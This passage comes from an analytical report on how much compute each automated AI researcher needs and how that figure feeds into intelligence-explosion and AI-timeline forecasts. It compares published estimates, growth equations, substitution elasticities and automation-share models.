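OpenAI's reasoning models fit the same rate. Each step from o1-preview to o1 to o3 added about one standard deviation in competitive programming and in a mathematics competition, and OpenAI said o3 used ten times as much compute as o1. Greenblatt gives less weight to two other comparisons that suggest faster gains. The correlation between brain size and IQ implies 2 to 6 standard deviations per tenfold increase, and the training of the Go program AlphaGo Zero implies 2 to 4.

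The exam evidence only weakly supports a claim about researchers. A standard deviation in SAT scores measures a difference between school leavers, and the gap between a good AI researcher and an excellent one may take much more or much less compute to cross. He acknowledges that he mixes spreads across the general population with spreads within a profession.

Greenblatt's two measures, rank and standard deviations, also diverge near the top of a field. In a field of two million people, gaining 1.2 standard deviations moves someone from about 134,000th place to 7,000th, close to the 20-fold change in rank. The same gain moves the 145th-best person past everyone in the field, a change of about 250-fold. Greenblatt suspects that rank is the better measure around the level of the best humans and that standard deviations work better beyond it.

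Converting ability into research also requires knowing how much faster research goes with better researchers, and Davidson has two estimates of this. The central parameters of his model imply that research becomes 4 times faster with each tenfold increase in effective training compute. His second estimate uses a survey of AI company researchers carried out for *AI 2027*, which implied that a company staffed entirely by top researchers would progress 6.25 times as fast as one staffed entirely by median researchers. Combined with Greenblatt's estimate of how much compute separates the two levels of ability, this implies that research becomes only 2.2 times faster with each tenfold increase. (He first got 1.5 because he had used the survey's figure for replacing a real company's staff, some of whom are already top researchers.) After three tenfold increases, research would be 64 times faster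 at the first rate and about 11 times faster at the second.

The figures differ partly because Greenblatt uses some of each tenfold increase in compute for copies and speed. If all of it went into quality, AI would cross the gap between median and top researchers with less compute, and the second figure would rise. Davidson also suspects that a survey comparing the very best researcher with the tenth-best would have found a steeper gain than one comparing the best with the median. But he conceded that his figure of 4 may put too much weight on quality.

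One reader objected to translating quality into numbers of people, because the best AI researchers might soon make advances that no number of humans working in parallel could make in the same time. Davidson's response was to measure the gain from a small improvement in ability, where the comparison with extra people makes sense, and assume that each further improvement of the same size speeds up research by the same factor. This avoids asking how many average researchers equal one genius, but no data supports the assumption about further improvements. Chan and colleagues expect that if many mediocre researchers can't replace one genius, the usual models underestimate how much improvements in AI would add to the workforce.

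### Duplicated effort

Economists usually represent duplication with an exponent, λ. If $L$ is the amount of research labour, the research input it provides is

$$L^{\lambda}$$

With λ = 1, twice as many researchers get twice as much done. With λ = 0.5, 500 times the labour provides

$$500^{0.5} \approx 22$$

times the research input, because people try the same ideas, wait for each other or work on less promising questions after others have taken the best ones. Davidson illustrated his answer about quality by supposing that three times as many researchers would speed up progress 1.5-fold. That is a λ of 0.37, and 500 times the labour would then count for only 10 times.

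That illustration also shows why Davidson found the 2.2 figure suspicious. Doubling the number of researchers at λ = 0.37 speeds up research 1.29 times, while doubling effective training compute, at 2.2 times per tenfold increase, speeds it up 1.27 times. A company would then do slightly better to run twice as many copies of its old model than the same number of copies of a better one, which seemed wrong to him.

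The penalty applies to the number of workers but not to their speed. Greenblatt's 20,000 instances, each working at 50 times human speed, are ten times as many workers as the company's 2,000 humans. At λ = 0.5 they provide $\sqrt{10} \times 50 \approx 158$ times the humans' research input, if nothing else slows them down. A million workers at human speed would provide only 22 times the humans' input, although they would supply the same total labor as the 20,000 faster instances.

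Published work differs on whether λ is greater than 1. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) requires it to be 1 or less. Chan and colleagues use 1.40, the average of estimates for three fields of AI research from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025). At 1.40, a 500-fold increase in labour would provide 6,000 times the research input, so each new researcher would make all the others more productive.

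That is hard to believe for an increase of this size. Ho and Whitfill measured labour by counting the people who published papers, during years when computing power was also growing rapidly. Chan and colleagues warn that estimates from such a period may credit researchers with some progress that came from more compute. They also point out that economists have tested these models against growth of a few percent a year, which is weak evidence about a 500-fold jump.

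### Chips for experiments

Each chip that runs an AI researcher is a chip that isn't testing anyone's idea. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* leaves this conflict out, because its model uses "compute" to mean only the chips on which automated researchers run. For a company dividing up a fixed stock of chips, experiments may be the larger expense. Giving one researcher 2,000 GPUs for a year at $2 per GPU-hour costs

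$$2{,}000 \times \$2 \times 8{,}760 \approx \$35\text{ million}$$

Running one AI researcher for a year costs $42,000 in the invented example and about $6 million at the price Greenblatt assumed for the first TED-AI. If each researcher also needs 2,000 GPUs, this 150-fold difference has little effect on how many researchers a company can support. A company with 500,000 H100-equivalents could support 250 at the lower price and 212 at the higher one.

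Companies can't give each of their current researchers 2,000 GPUs. For 2,000 researchers, that would take 4 million GPUs, about twice as many as Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had at the end of 2025. The effect of adding AI researchers therefore depends on how well labour can make up for a shortage of experiments. Careful thought might replace some experiments, for instance by ruling out bad ideas or finding a smaller test that answers the same question.

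Whitfill and Wu estimated how far this substitution goes, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They assumed that research effort depends on research compute $K$ and labour $L$ through a standard production function,

$$F=\left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}+(1-\gamma)L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

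where γ is the weight on compute and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one input replaces the other. If σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. If it is below 1, research effort hits a ceiling however much labour the company adds. At 0, extra labour without extra compute achieves nothing.

A company that minimises its costs will buy more compute per employee as compute gets cheaper relative to wages, and σ measures how strongly it responds. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, which makes labour and compute good substitutes. When they replaced research compute with the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models, they got −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0.

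Both versions use the same data, in which compute took a growing share of spending. In the first version, compute was getting cheaper, and buyers who spend a larger share on something as it gets cheaper are substituting it for something else. In the second, the largest models grew so quickly that a frontier-scale experiment became more expensive, even compared with wages. Buyers who spend a larger share on something as its price rises probably can't replace it with something else.

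The second estimate has a serious weakness, which Whitfill and Wu acknowledge. They had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute for every company and year, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption holds the number of frontier-scale experiments constant. The first estimate is sensitive to how compute prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu calculated them another way, σ fell from above 1 to 0.89, though the paper describes the results of its robustness checks as qualitatively similar.

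Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed, and the open question is whether small experiments can replace large ones. If researchers could extrapolate reliably from experiments a thousandth of the size, they could run a thousand times as many useful experiments on the same chips. More efficient training doesn't help by itself, because it reduces the compute needed for experiments and for the frontier models they have to keep up with by the same proportion.

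### What AI researchers expected

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) approached the question through interviews, held in March 2024, with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced each employee, with the same skills and 30 times the thinking speed, which is 900 times the labour. The company would have enough additional compute to run the copies, and its compute for training and experiments would keep growing at its recent rate. (Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* uses the same 30 copies at 30 times human speed to define full automation.)

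The researchers guessed that AI progress would go 2 to 20 times faster, and most said the main constraint was how long experiments take to run. One said a backlog of experiments was already waiting for compute. Small experiments would speed up most, because most of the time they take is spent on coding. But some methods work only at scale. One researcher gave the example of training on human feedback, which works on GPT-3 but might not have improved GPT-2.

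They disagreed about how much the choice of experiments could improve. One thought that people already choose well and that noisy results limit any further gain. Another suspected that a few experiments provide most of the value, so better selection could bring enormous gains. A third expected large savings from eliminating "bugs" in a broad sense, including running an experiment and only then realising that it addressed the wrong question.

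If 900 times the labour produces 2 to 20 times the progress, then progress grows as labour raised to a power between 0.10 and 0.44. This exponent combines the effects of duplication, waiting and scarce compute. The estimates come from only five people in the interviewers' own networks, who were guessing about a situation nobody had seen. Still, their range is far below the 900-fold increase in labour. The table shows the effect of 500 times the labour under each assumption separately. Experiment compute is held fixed, except for the interviews, where it grows at its usual rate. The rows for Whitfill and Wu give labour and compute equal weight.

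| Assumption | Research input or pace, compared with before |
|---|---|
| No correction | 500 times |
| Whitfill and Wu, research compute (σ = 2.58) | 167 times |
| Duplication with λ = 0.5 | 22 times |
| Whitfill and Wu, alternative compute prices (σ = 0.89) | 13 times |
| Forethought interviews (exponent 0.10 to 0.44) | 2 to 15 times |
| Whitfill and Wu, frontier experiments (σ = 0) | No change |

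### When it pays to run no AI researchers

Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* quotes Sholto Douglas, then a researcher on Google DeepMind's Gemini models, who thought the programme would be "maybe five times faster with 10 times more compute". It argues that if chips are this valuable for experiments, and the best human researchers already have more ideas than they can test, running an AI with equally good ideas only takes chips away from experiments. The company should then run no copies of the AI until its ideas are better than the best humans'.

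Whether this follows depends on the compute per researcher. Douglas's remark implies that progress grows with compute to the power of 0.7, since $10^{0.7} \approx 5$. Suppose labour gets the remaining 0.3, and a company with 500,000 H100-equivalents uses a tenth of them for experiments, which is Inference Magazine's own very rough guess at the usual share. It employs 2,000 people. Moving chips from experiments to an AI researcher no better than its staff pays off as long as the researcher needs fewer than

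$$\frac{0.3}{0.7}\times\frac{50{,}000}{2{,}000} \approx 11\ \text{H100-equivalents}$$

or about $190,000 a year. Greenblatt's first TED-AI would need around 360 for each human-equivalent, so at his price the company should indeed run none. At 2.4, the figure from the invented example, it should run about 4,900. Even then research would go only 1.2 times as fast, because those AI researchers would take nearly a quarter of the chips for experiments. If they were ten times cheaper again, the company would run 61,000 of them and research would go 2.2 times as fast.

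A company could also take the chips from those it uses to serve customers, which are about 60% of the total by Inference Magazine's guess. It would lose revenue, but with 100,000 of those chips it could run 42,000 human-equivalents at the invented rate without cancelling any experiments. By the same formula, research would then be 2.5 times as fast.

The argument also treats a researcher mainly as a source of ideas. AI can also help by writing code, watching training runs and finding faults, none of which requires it to have better ideas than anyone else. OpenAI's staff have shown that this help is useful by using thousands of dollars' worth of agents a day while still choosing the projects themselves. Inference Magazine had expected little benefit, because it thought writing experiments was a small part of the job.

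*TasteVal* is a more direct test because it measures how much experiment compute good decisions save. Human experts and AI models each directed experiments on a single H100 for up to 40 hours, and the same coding agent implemented the experiments for both. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as compute-efficient as the best expert attempt on each task (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). A run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 with a human expert. On this narrow measure, AI has already met Inference Magazine's condition.

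The model saved little GPU time in these experiments. A factor of 2.3 cuts 40 hours of GPU time to about 17, which saves $57 at the $2.50 an hour that *TasteVal* uses. If GPU time accounted for $100 of the $282, the agents cost $182, though part of that paid for the coding agent that the human experts also used. An experiment on 1,000 H100s might need about as much thought and would save $57,000 if the model's advantage carried over. A company would therefore benefit most from using AI thinking on its largest experiments. Needing fewer GPU hours also saves time, which adding chips can't always do, because running more experiments at once gives a researcher fewer chances to learn from one before designing the next.

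More thinking seems to replace some experiments. Across four settings, Claude Opus 5.0 became more compute-efficient as it used more tokens per run. At the highest setting, it often wrote down numerical predictions before an experiment and listed the results that would make it stop early. However, the models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result was significant. In the strongest human runs, the experts first measured how much scores varied by chance and later ignored any improvement smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result.

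*TasteVal* also gave everyone the problem to solve and, in most runs, a quick and reliable score. When Opus 5.0 did four tasks without being told the scoring method, its compute efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. The drop wasn't statistically significant, and the experts had worked with the score. The test didn't measure how well an AI chooses which problems to use compute on, and an AI that chose badly could waste far more compute than it saved by designing good experiments.

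## How the cost per researcher enters forecasts of AI progress

A count of AI researchers holds only for one moment, because better software lets the same chips run more of them, or more able ones. Those researchers then improve the software further. If this cycle keeps speeding up without more chips, the result is a software intelligence explosion. Some models of the cycle depend heavily on the compute per researcher, while others leave it out.

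### The growth equation

Chan and colleagues model the cycle with an equation that economists use for innovation in general:

$$\frac{dA}{dt}=A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda},\qquad E=kA$$

$A$ is the quality of AI software, and $dA/dt$ is the speed at which it improves. $E$ is the amount of effective research labour, and λ is the exponent that converts labour into research input. β measures how much harder improvements become as software gets better. With β = 0, a fixed amount of labour raises $A$ by the same percentage every year, while with β = 1 it adds the same absolute amount, so the percentage shrinks. The constant $k$ is the research labour that each unit of software quality provides. The equation assumes that AI does all the research, and it ignores limits on data and experiment compute.

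The compute per researcher helps determine $k$. If a company runs its AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips $C$, and one human-equivalent needs $q$ chips when $A = 1$, then $k = C/q$. The relationship is clearest when $A$ measures inference efficiency, because doubling $A$ then halves the chips each researcher needs. Software can also make training more efficient, which makes the AI researchers more capable rather than more numerous. Chan and colleagues make the "potentially questionable" assumption that the effective number of researchers still rises in proportion to $A$ in that case.

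Substituting $kA$ for $E$ gives the growth rate of software quality:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt}=k^{\lambda}A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

Progress accelerates if this rate rises as $A$ rises, which happens when λ is greater than β. Forecasters usually write this condition as $r > 1$, where $r = \lambda/\beta$ is the returns to research effort. If $r$ is below 1, progress slows, and if $r$ equals 1, progress continues at a constant rate.

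The condition doesn't contain $k$, so in this model a high compute requirement per AI researcher can't prevent an acceleration, but it can make the acceleration very slow. If each researcher needs ten times the compute, $k$ falls to a tenth, and the growth rate at every level of $A$ falls by a factor of $10^{\lambda}$. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, that factor is about 3, and progress that would have taken five months takes 16. If $\lambda$ is 1.40, the value Chan and colleagues use, the factor is 25, and the same progress takes more than ten years.

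Ho and Whitfill's estimates, the source of that value, also give an average β of 1.01. Their central estimates of $r$ for the three fields range from 1.2 to 1.9, with 90% intervals of 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Only the third interval excludes values below 1, at which the cycle fades. The true value could be higher, because most such estimates leave out improvements that companies make to a model after its main training run. It could also be lower if more compute produced some of the measured gains. Either way, $r$ must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits.

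### Ten times faster in 17 months

Chan and colleagues use these averages to calculate how long progress would take to become ten times faster. Since λ − β is 0.39, the growth rate rises by a factor of $2^{0.39}$, or about 1.31, whenever $A$ doubles. Each doubling therefore takes about 76% as long as the one before. Reaching ten times the original rate takes 8.5 doublings, which they round up to nine. They assume 4.5 months for the first doubling and add up the series:

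$$4.5\times\frac{1-0.76^{9}}{1-0.76}\approx 17\text{ months}$$

By then, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

If the series continued forever, the total would still be under 19 months, so the equation predicts infinitely good software less than two months after progress becomes ten times faster. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that such models break down at this extreme, because people or AIs must solve some problems in sequence and hardware speed is limited. The calculation is therefore much better suited to the first few doublings than to later ones.

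The 4.5-month figure doesn't depend on their estimate of millions of AI researchers. It comes from estimates of how quickly training efficiency now doubles through software improvements made by human researchers with AI help. Using the same figure for the first doubling after full automation assumes that the AI workforce starts out doing as much research as today's workforce does.

The next table shows the results when the equation does include the head count, assuming that 2,000 people now double software quality every 4.5 months and that AI replaces all of them.

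| Human-equivalents at full automation | First doubling, λ = 0.5 | First doubling, λ = 1.40 |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| 20,000 (Greenblatt's first estimate) | 43 days | 5 days |
| 1 million | 6 days | 33 minutes |
| 20 million (Chan and colleagues) | 33 hours | 30 seconds |

Putting both λ = 1.40 and 20 million researchers into this equation implies that the quality of AI software would double in 30 seconds, which is impossible when a single large training run takes months. Chan and colleagues avoid this result by starting from today's pace. If AI labour needed little compute and experiments were not much of a bottleneck, the first doubling could be considerably faster than they assume, and their 17 months would be too long. If a shortage of experiment compute held back a larger workforce, today's pace might be about right as a starting point, or even too fast.

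### People and AI researchers together

The equation also starts at the moment when AI takes over all the research. Before then, the company has both its human staff, $L$, and its AI researchers, so $E = L + kA$. Improving the software by 1% now raises total labour by less than 1%, because it does nothing for the humans. If AI supplies a share $s$ of the labour, progress accelerates only when

$$s\,r>1$$

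With $r$ at 1.39, progress can accelerate on fixed hardware only if AI supplies at least 72% of the research labour, or 2.6 human-equivalents for every person. A company with 2,000 researchers would need about 5,200. Greenblatt's 20,000 would be enough. But if his first expert-level systems cost 100 times as much as a human instead of ten times, the company could run only 2,000, and software would have to become 2.6 times more efficient first.

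The compute per researcher therefore affects when an acceleration can begin, but it is not part of the long-run condition. This version still assumes that AI can do every part of the job and that human and AI labour can be added together. Neither assumption is true of today's systems, which can do some research tasks with very little compute and others not at all.

### When to take a head count at face value

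In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI models research labour as a range of tasks instead of the single quantity used in the usual equation. The usual equation implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible. The equation also implies that enough copies of a weak model could replace a strong one.

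Tadepalli supposes that AI can do a share α of research tasks and that only humans can do the rest. The company has $L$ human researchers and enough inference compute for $X$ human-equivalents on the tasks AI can do. If it assigns both as well as possible, its research capacity is

$$R=\left[\alpha\left(\frac{X}{\alpha}\right)^{-\rho}+(1-\alpha)\left(\frac{L}{1-\alpha}\right)^{-\rho}\right]^{-1/\rho},\quad \rho=\frac{1-\sigma}{\sigma},\quad\text{if }\alpha\le\frac{X}{L+X}$$

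and $R = L + X$ if α is larger than that. $X/\alpha$ is the amount of AI labour per automated task, and $L/(1-\alpha)$ is the amount of human labour per remaining task. The elasticity σ measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for too little work on another. Tadepalli takes it to be less than 1, which means that neglected tasks hold back the whole project.

Only when $R = L + X$ does each AI human-equivalent add as much as another person would. With 2,000 people and 20 million human-equivalents, this requires

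$$\alpha\ge\frac{20{,}000{,}000}{20{,}002{,}000}\approx 99.99\%$$

With Greenblatt's 20,000, it requires only 91%. The larger the claimed AI workforce, the closer AI must come to doing every task before the number can be taken literally.

The formula also has a ceiling. Even with unlimited AI labour, research capacity can't exceed

$$\frac{L}{(1-\alpha)^{1/(1-\sigma)}}$$

because the humans still have to do the remaining tasks. Tadepalli uses σ = 0.61. If AI can do half the tasks, the ceiling is then $2^{1/0.39}$, or about 6 times what the humans could do alone.

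The table gives research capacity as a multiple of what 2,000 people could do without AI. The last column assumes σ = 0, so extra work on one task can't make up for any shortage on another.

| Share of tasks AI can do | 20,000 AI human-equivalents, σ = 0.61 | 20 million, σ = 0.61 | 20 million, σ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3 | 5.9 | 2 |
| 90% | 11 | 315 | 10 |
| 99% | 11 | 7,800 | 100 |
| 99.99% | 11 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

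When AI can do half the tasks, cutting the compute per AI researcher by a factor of a thousand raises research capacity from 4.3 to 5.9. When AI can do nearly all of them, the same cut raises capacity about 900-fold. The compute per researcher therefore hardly matters while people still do a large part of the work, but is extremely important near full automation. How close to full automation AI must get before the compute matters depends on σ, which nobody has measured for AI research. Tadepalli took a value of 0.61 from a model of the whole economy.

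A TED-AI can do every research task by definition, so its head count passes this test, though duplicated effort and scarce experiments may still reduce what the researchers achieve. Estimates based on today's agents fail it because they count only tasks that current models can do. Chan and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that by August 2026 its AI systems were completing 26% of research and development work with only high-level human supervision. If α were 26%, unlimited AI labour would raise research capacity at most 2.2-fold. The 26% figure is only a rough match for α, since Anthropic rated 378 categories of work by degree of automation and published only the totals. Still, this limit suggests why millions of "digital workers" haven't made AI research thousands of times faster.

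### Two conditions for an explosion

The ceiling also changes the condition for an explosion. In Tadepalli's model, software progress must make AI both more efficient, so that fixed hardware supplies more and more AI labour, and more capable, so that fewer and fewer tasks are left for humans. If only efficiency improves, the company gets much more labour for some tasks but still has to wait for people to do the others. Improving capability alone spreads the same amount of AI labour over more tasks.

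Tadepalli calculates one return for efficiency and another for the human ceiling. Each return is the number of times that quantity doubles when cumulative research input doubles, and an explosion requires both returns to exceed 1. Like $r > 1$, these conditions do not depend on the level of compute per researcher, but one of them now depends on how fast it falls.

The efficiency return is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research labour:

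$$\frac{0.92}{0.86}=1.07$$

Both rates are in logarithmic units, and they correspond to efficiency growing 2.5-fold a year and the staff of leading AI companies growing 2.4-fold. The labour figure comes from counts of staff since late 2022. For efficiency, Tadepalli combines four estimates:

| Estimate of efficiency growth | Yearly rate (log units) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Inference cost of a fixed GPQA score, from Gundlach and colleagues | 1.17 | 1/2 |
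| Training compute for a fixed performance, language models | 0.99 | 1/6 |
| Training compute for a fixed performance, image classification | 0.92 | 1/6 |
| Language-model gains that don't depend on scale | 0.09 | 1/6 |

The estimate in the last row comes from researchers who retrained older model designs with and without particular innovations. They found that only a factor of 2.6 of the roughly 7,000-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023 was independent of scale. This may matter a good deal for an explosion on fixed hardware, even if the estimate looks like an outlier, because innovations that mainly help larger training runs are less useful when the runs stop getting larger.

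The weights are a matter of judgement, and the result is sensitive to them. Inference costs alone would give a return of 1.36, and the scale-independent gains alone 0.10. If experiment compute counts as research input, the growth rate of total research input (the denominator) rises from 0.86 to 1.15 and the efficiency return falls to 0.80, which is too low for an explosion.

Measuring capability is harder, because nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which measures how long humans take to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. The time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, a continuous growth rate of 1.93 per year. Tadepalli attributes 46% of this growth to software, which is the share that would continue on fixed hardware.

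A longer horizon automates more work, but how much depends on how research time is divided between short and long tasks. Tadepalli fits a curve to the time people took on METR's tasks and finds that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work still left to humans. This corresponds to a slope of 1.31 in the fitted curve. The capability return is then

$$\frac{1.31\times 0.46\times 1.93}{(1-0.61)\times 0.86}\approx 3.5$$

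or 3.45 before rounding the inputs. Each doubling of cumulative research would shrink the human share of tasks by a factor of 2.5 and raise the human ceiling 11-fold.

The curve is a weak point because Tadepalli fitted its tail to only 15 tasks longer than four hours. The longest took 18.5 hours, whereas research projects can last months. Starting the fit at one hour gives a slope of 0.52, which would cut the return to 1.4. METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, and much research has neither. The capability condition still has more room for error than the efficiency condition, which fails if efficiency grew just 7% more slowly than estimated.

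To combine these uncertainties, Tadepalli drew 200,000 sets of inputs from ranges based on the published evidence. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of the draws, only the capability return did in 37%, only the efficiency return did in 7%, and neither did in the remaining 7%. The 95% interval was 0.45 to 2.52 for the efficiency return and 0.60 to 8.22 for the capability return. The median capability return was 2.01, well below the central estimate of 3.45, because many draws combine less favourable inputs.

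The 49% is the share of draws from input ranges that Tadepalli chose. He warns against treating it as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the data are too noisy, and too much about the past, to support a precise probability. The model leaves out experiment compute, so a shortage of experiments could prevent an explosion even if both conditions hold. The model also never reaches full automation, and it counts AI judgement that surpasses the best human's only as a gain in efficiency on that task. Superhuman judgement might therefore cause an explosion that the model would not predict.

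Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the model, while learning the other five inputs together would remove 24%. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. For this forecast, knowing how quickly the compute per researcher is falling is therefore more valuable than knowing what it is today.

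### Running costs in models that forecast dates

Other models forecast when AI will reach particular milestones. The AI Futures Model's milestone definitions limit how much of a company's compute the AI can use, to 5% for an automated coder and 1% for a superhuman AI researcher. The model assigns fixed shares of compute to training, experiments and automated coding. In the model, once AI can do a coding task, it can do more of that work per unit of compute as it improves.

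These limits can delay a milestone by years. Suppose a company has 500,000 H100-equivalents and 2,000 research staff. A superhuman AI researcher must also qualify as an automated coder, so the two limits together allow 6% of the chips, or 15 H100-equivalents for each person replaced. Greenblatt's first TED-AI would need about 360 for each person, so the compute it needs would have to fall 24-fold before it met the definition. That would take 2.7 years if software improved 3.2-fold a year and the company bought no more chips.

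The forecasts have changed quickly. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's authors, moved his median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The forecasters shortened their timelines slightly again in August, in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, when they also began to use AI companies' revenue and the speed-up AI gives to programmers as evidence. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, which discusses a later update, the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He presents this as a disagreement with the AI Futures Project, which evidently thinks it more likely. He would still be surprised if nothing close to such a researcher existed by the end of 2028.

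After full automation, forecasts from the AI Futures Model depend mainly on research taste. In 38% of simulations with the December 2025 version, improvements in taste alone made each doubling of research speed come faster than the last. With median inputs, however, each doubling took 20% longer than the one before. This test compares how fast taste improves with how fast ideas become harder to find, so it doesn't involve the number of researchers. The AI Futures Project, which built the model, considers the number of parallel workers a much less natural unit than the quality of research taste. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow the automated coder within a year and a 60% chance within three years.

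A simpler model removes running costs by assumption. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) supposes that AI does automated tasks so much faster than people that only the remaining human work takes any time. If AI can do a fraction $f$ of the work, research labour becomes

$$\frac{1}{1-f}$$

times as productive, or 100 times at 99%. This is Tadepalli's ceiling with σ = 0. A company with 2,000 people would need 198,000 AI human-equivalents to reach it, and with only 20,000 it would get an 11-fold increase. The assumption is harmless if AI labour is as cheap as Epoch AI's estimates suggest, but badly wrong at the point of 99% automation if Greenblatt is right. The model's author built it and wrote it up in about 15 hours and expected that some of its assumptions might change.

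In Epoch AI's economic model *GATE* (2025), AI automates a growing share of tasks across the economy, and investors respond by building more computing capacity. The model divides that capacity between training and inference, so each additional AI worker uses compute that could have trained a better model. Research on hardware and software increases what the same spending can achieve. Running costs affect the date of AGI only indirectly, because the model estimates the training compute AGI requires from comparisons with the brain. According to the AI Futures Project, GATE's median settings put AGI in 2034.

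Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden's model in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) starts after AI has automated AI research. It assumes that the company has enough compute to run 30 fast copies of every employee, so the user never enters the compute needed per researcher. That figure can affect the forecast only through the initial speed-up in software progress, which Davidson and Houlden guess is between 2-fold and 32-fold. They combine this with a central estimate of 1.2 for $r$, in a range from 0.4 to 3.6, and a guess about how far software is from its physical limits. They conclude that an explosion has about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten years into less than one. Someone who expects the first expert-level AI to need a lot of compute should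 choose a smaller initial speed-up, which would make both outcomes less likely.

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse take a less elaborate approach in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), also from Forethought. They extrapolate current trends, in which inference compute grows about 2.5-fold a year and the efficiency of running AI about 10-fold. Multiplied together, these make AI research effort grow 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows about 4%. In a forecast of this kind, a mistake about the cost per researcher shifts the dates without changing the speed of growth. If AI researchers cost ten times as much as expected, the same amount of research effort arrives

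$$\frac{\ln 10}{\ln 25}\approx 0.7\text{ years}$$

later, or about nine months. If efficiency improves only 3.2-fold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues estimate for software alone, the delay is 13 months. That is far milder than the 25-fold stretching of every duration in the growth equation with λ = 1.40. The extrapolation takes the rate of progress as given, whereas in the growth equation expensive AI researchers also slow the research that would make them cheaper.

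In *The economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), Tom Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback from AI into its own development isn't yet strong enough to keep accelerating progress without growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. Chan and colleagues accept this finding but think newer systems are probably approaching the threshold. At current rates of efficiency improvement, they expect an automated workforce to grow 100-fold within months or years, whereas the number of American researchers took seven decades to grow that much.

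## How to read and check a published figure

Forecasters publish these estimates as head counts, tokens, hourly costs or multiples of human pay. Each can be converted to H100-equivalents per researcher with a few divisions. The forecasters don't give their results in this form, so the arithmetic below is this report's.

| Estimate | Calculation | H100-equivalents per researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | 480,000 chips for 20 million researchers | 0.024 |
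| Epoch AI | 480,000 chips for 7 million workers | 0.07 |
| Milkweed | Half an H100-hour per hour of labour, divided by 4.2 | 0.12 |
| Carlsmith's brain estimate | 10^15 FLOP/s, or one H100 at peak, divided by 4.2 | 0.24 |
| Greenblatt's first TED-AI | $3,000 per hour of work at $2 per H100-hour, divided by 4.2 | 360 |

Greenblatt rounded 4.2 to 4, which gives 375. Either way, the highest figure is about 15,000 times the lowest.

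The 480,000 figure is Epoch AI's estimate of how many chips OpenAI used to run models in 2025. Epoch AI's 90% interval for OpenAI's total stock is 800,000 to 1.4 million chips. Chan and colleagues don't say how many chips their researchers would need, so their row uses the same 480,000. But they assumed about half as many tokens a day as Epoch AI did, and reducing the chip count in proportion would lower their figure to 0.013.

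The brain row uses the H100's peak speed. The fleet in Epoch AI's estimate does about 10^25 FLOP a day, or 2.4 × 10^14 FLOP/s per chip, which is a quarter of that peak. At this speed, running one brain takes four chips by Carlsmith's estimate, and the figure per researcher rises from 0.24 to 1.

Greenblatt's figure in the table depends on the price of renting a chip. Alpha One Index's *AI inference benchmarks*, an undated price list and not a strong source, gives $2.50 to $4.50 an hour for an H100, which would lower his figure to between 160 and 290. At the Amazon price Milkweed used, about $12 an hour, it would be 60. At $2 an hour, Milkweed's figure would rise to 0.7. The two estimates differ 500-fold in dollars but 3,000-fold in the table, and the extra factor of six comes entirely from the difference in rental prices.

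That price may also rise as AI improves. In his newsletter, Jack Clark of Anthropic relays the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's argument that smarter models will make chips more expensive, because the same chip can then be used to make more money. If a chip could do a software engineer's job, the price of renting it should rise towards an engineer's pay. Greenblatt's calculation leaves this effect out.

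### Disagreements and different questions

Chan and colleagues disagree with Epoch AI about whether a day of research takes 500,000 tokens or 2.7 million. A company with good logs could measure this for its own agents, along with how close its chips come to their peak speed and how much each chip costs per hour.

Another rough data point comes from SemiAnalysis, whose analysts use agents for spreadsheets, charts and financial models. One reader estimated from their published examples that eight hours of an analyst's work costs $7 to $30 in Claude Opus 4.7 tokens. At $2 per H100-hour, that is 0.10 to 0.45 H100-equivalents per worker, or less after subtracting the profit margin in the token price. This range is reassuringly close to the middle of the table, though the work is office analysis, not AI research.

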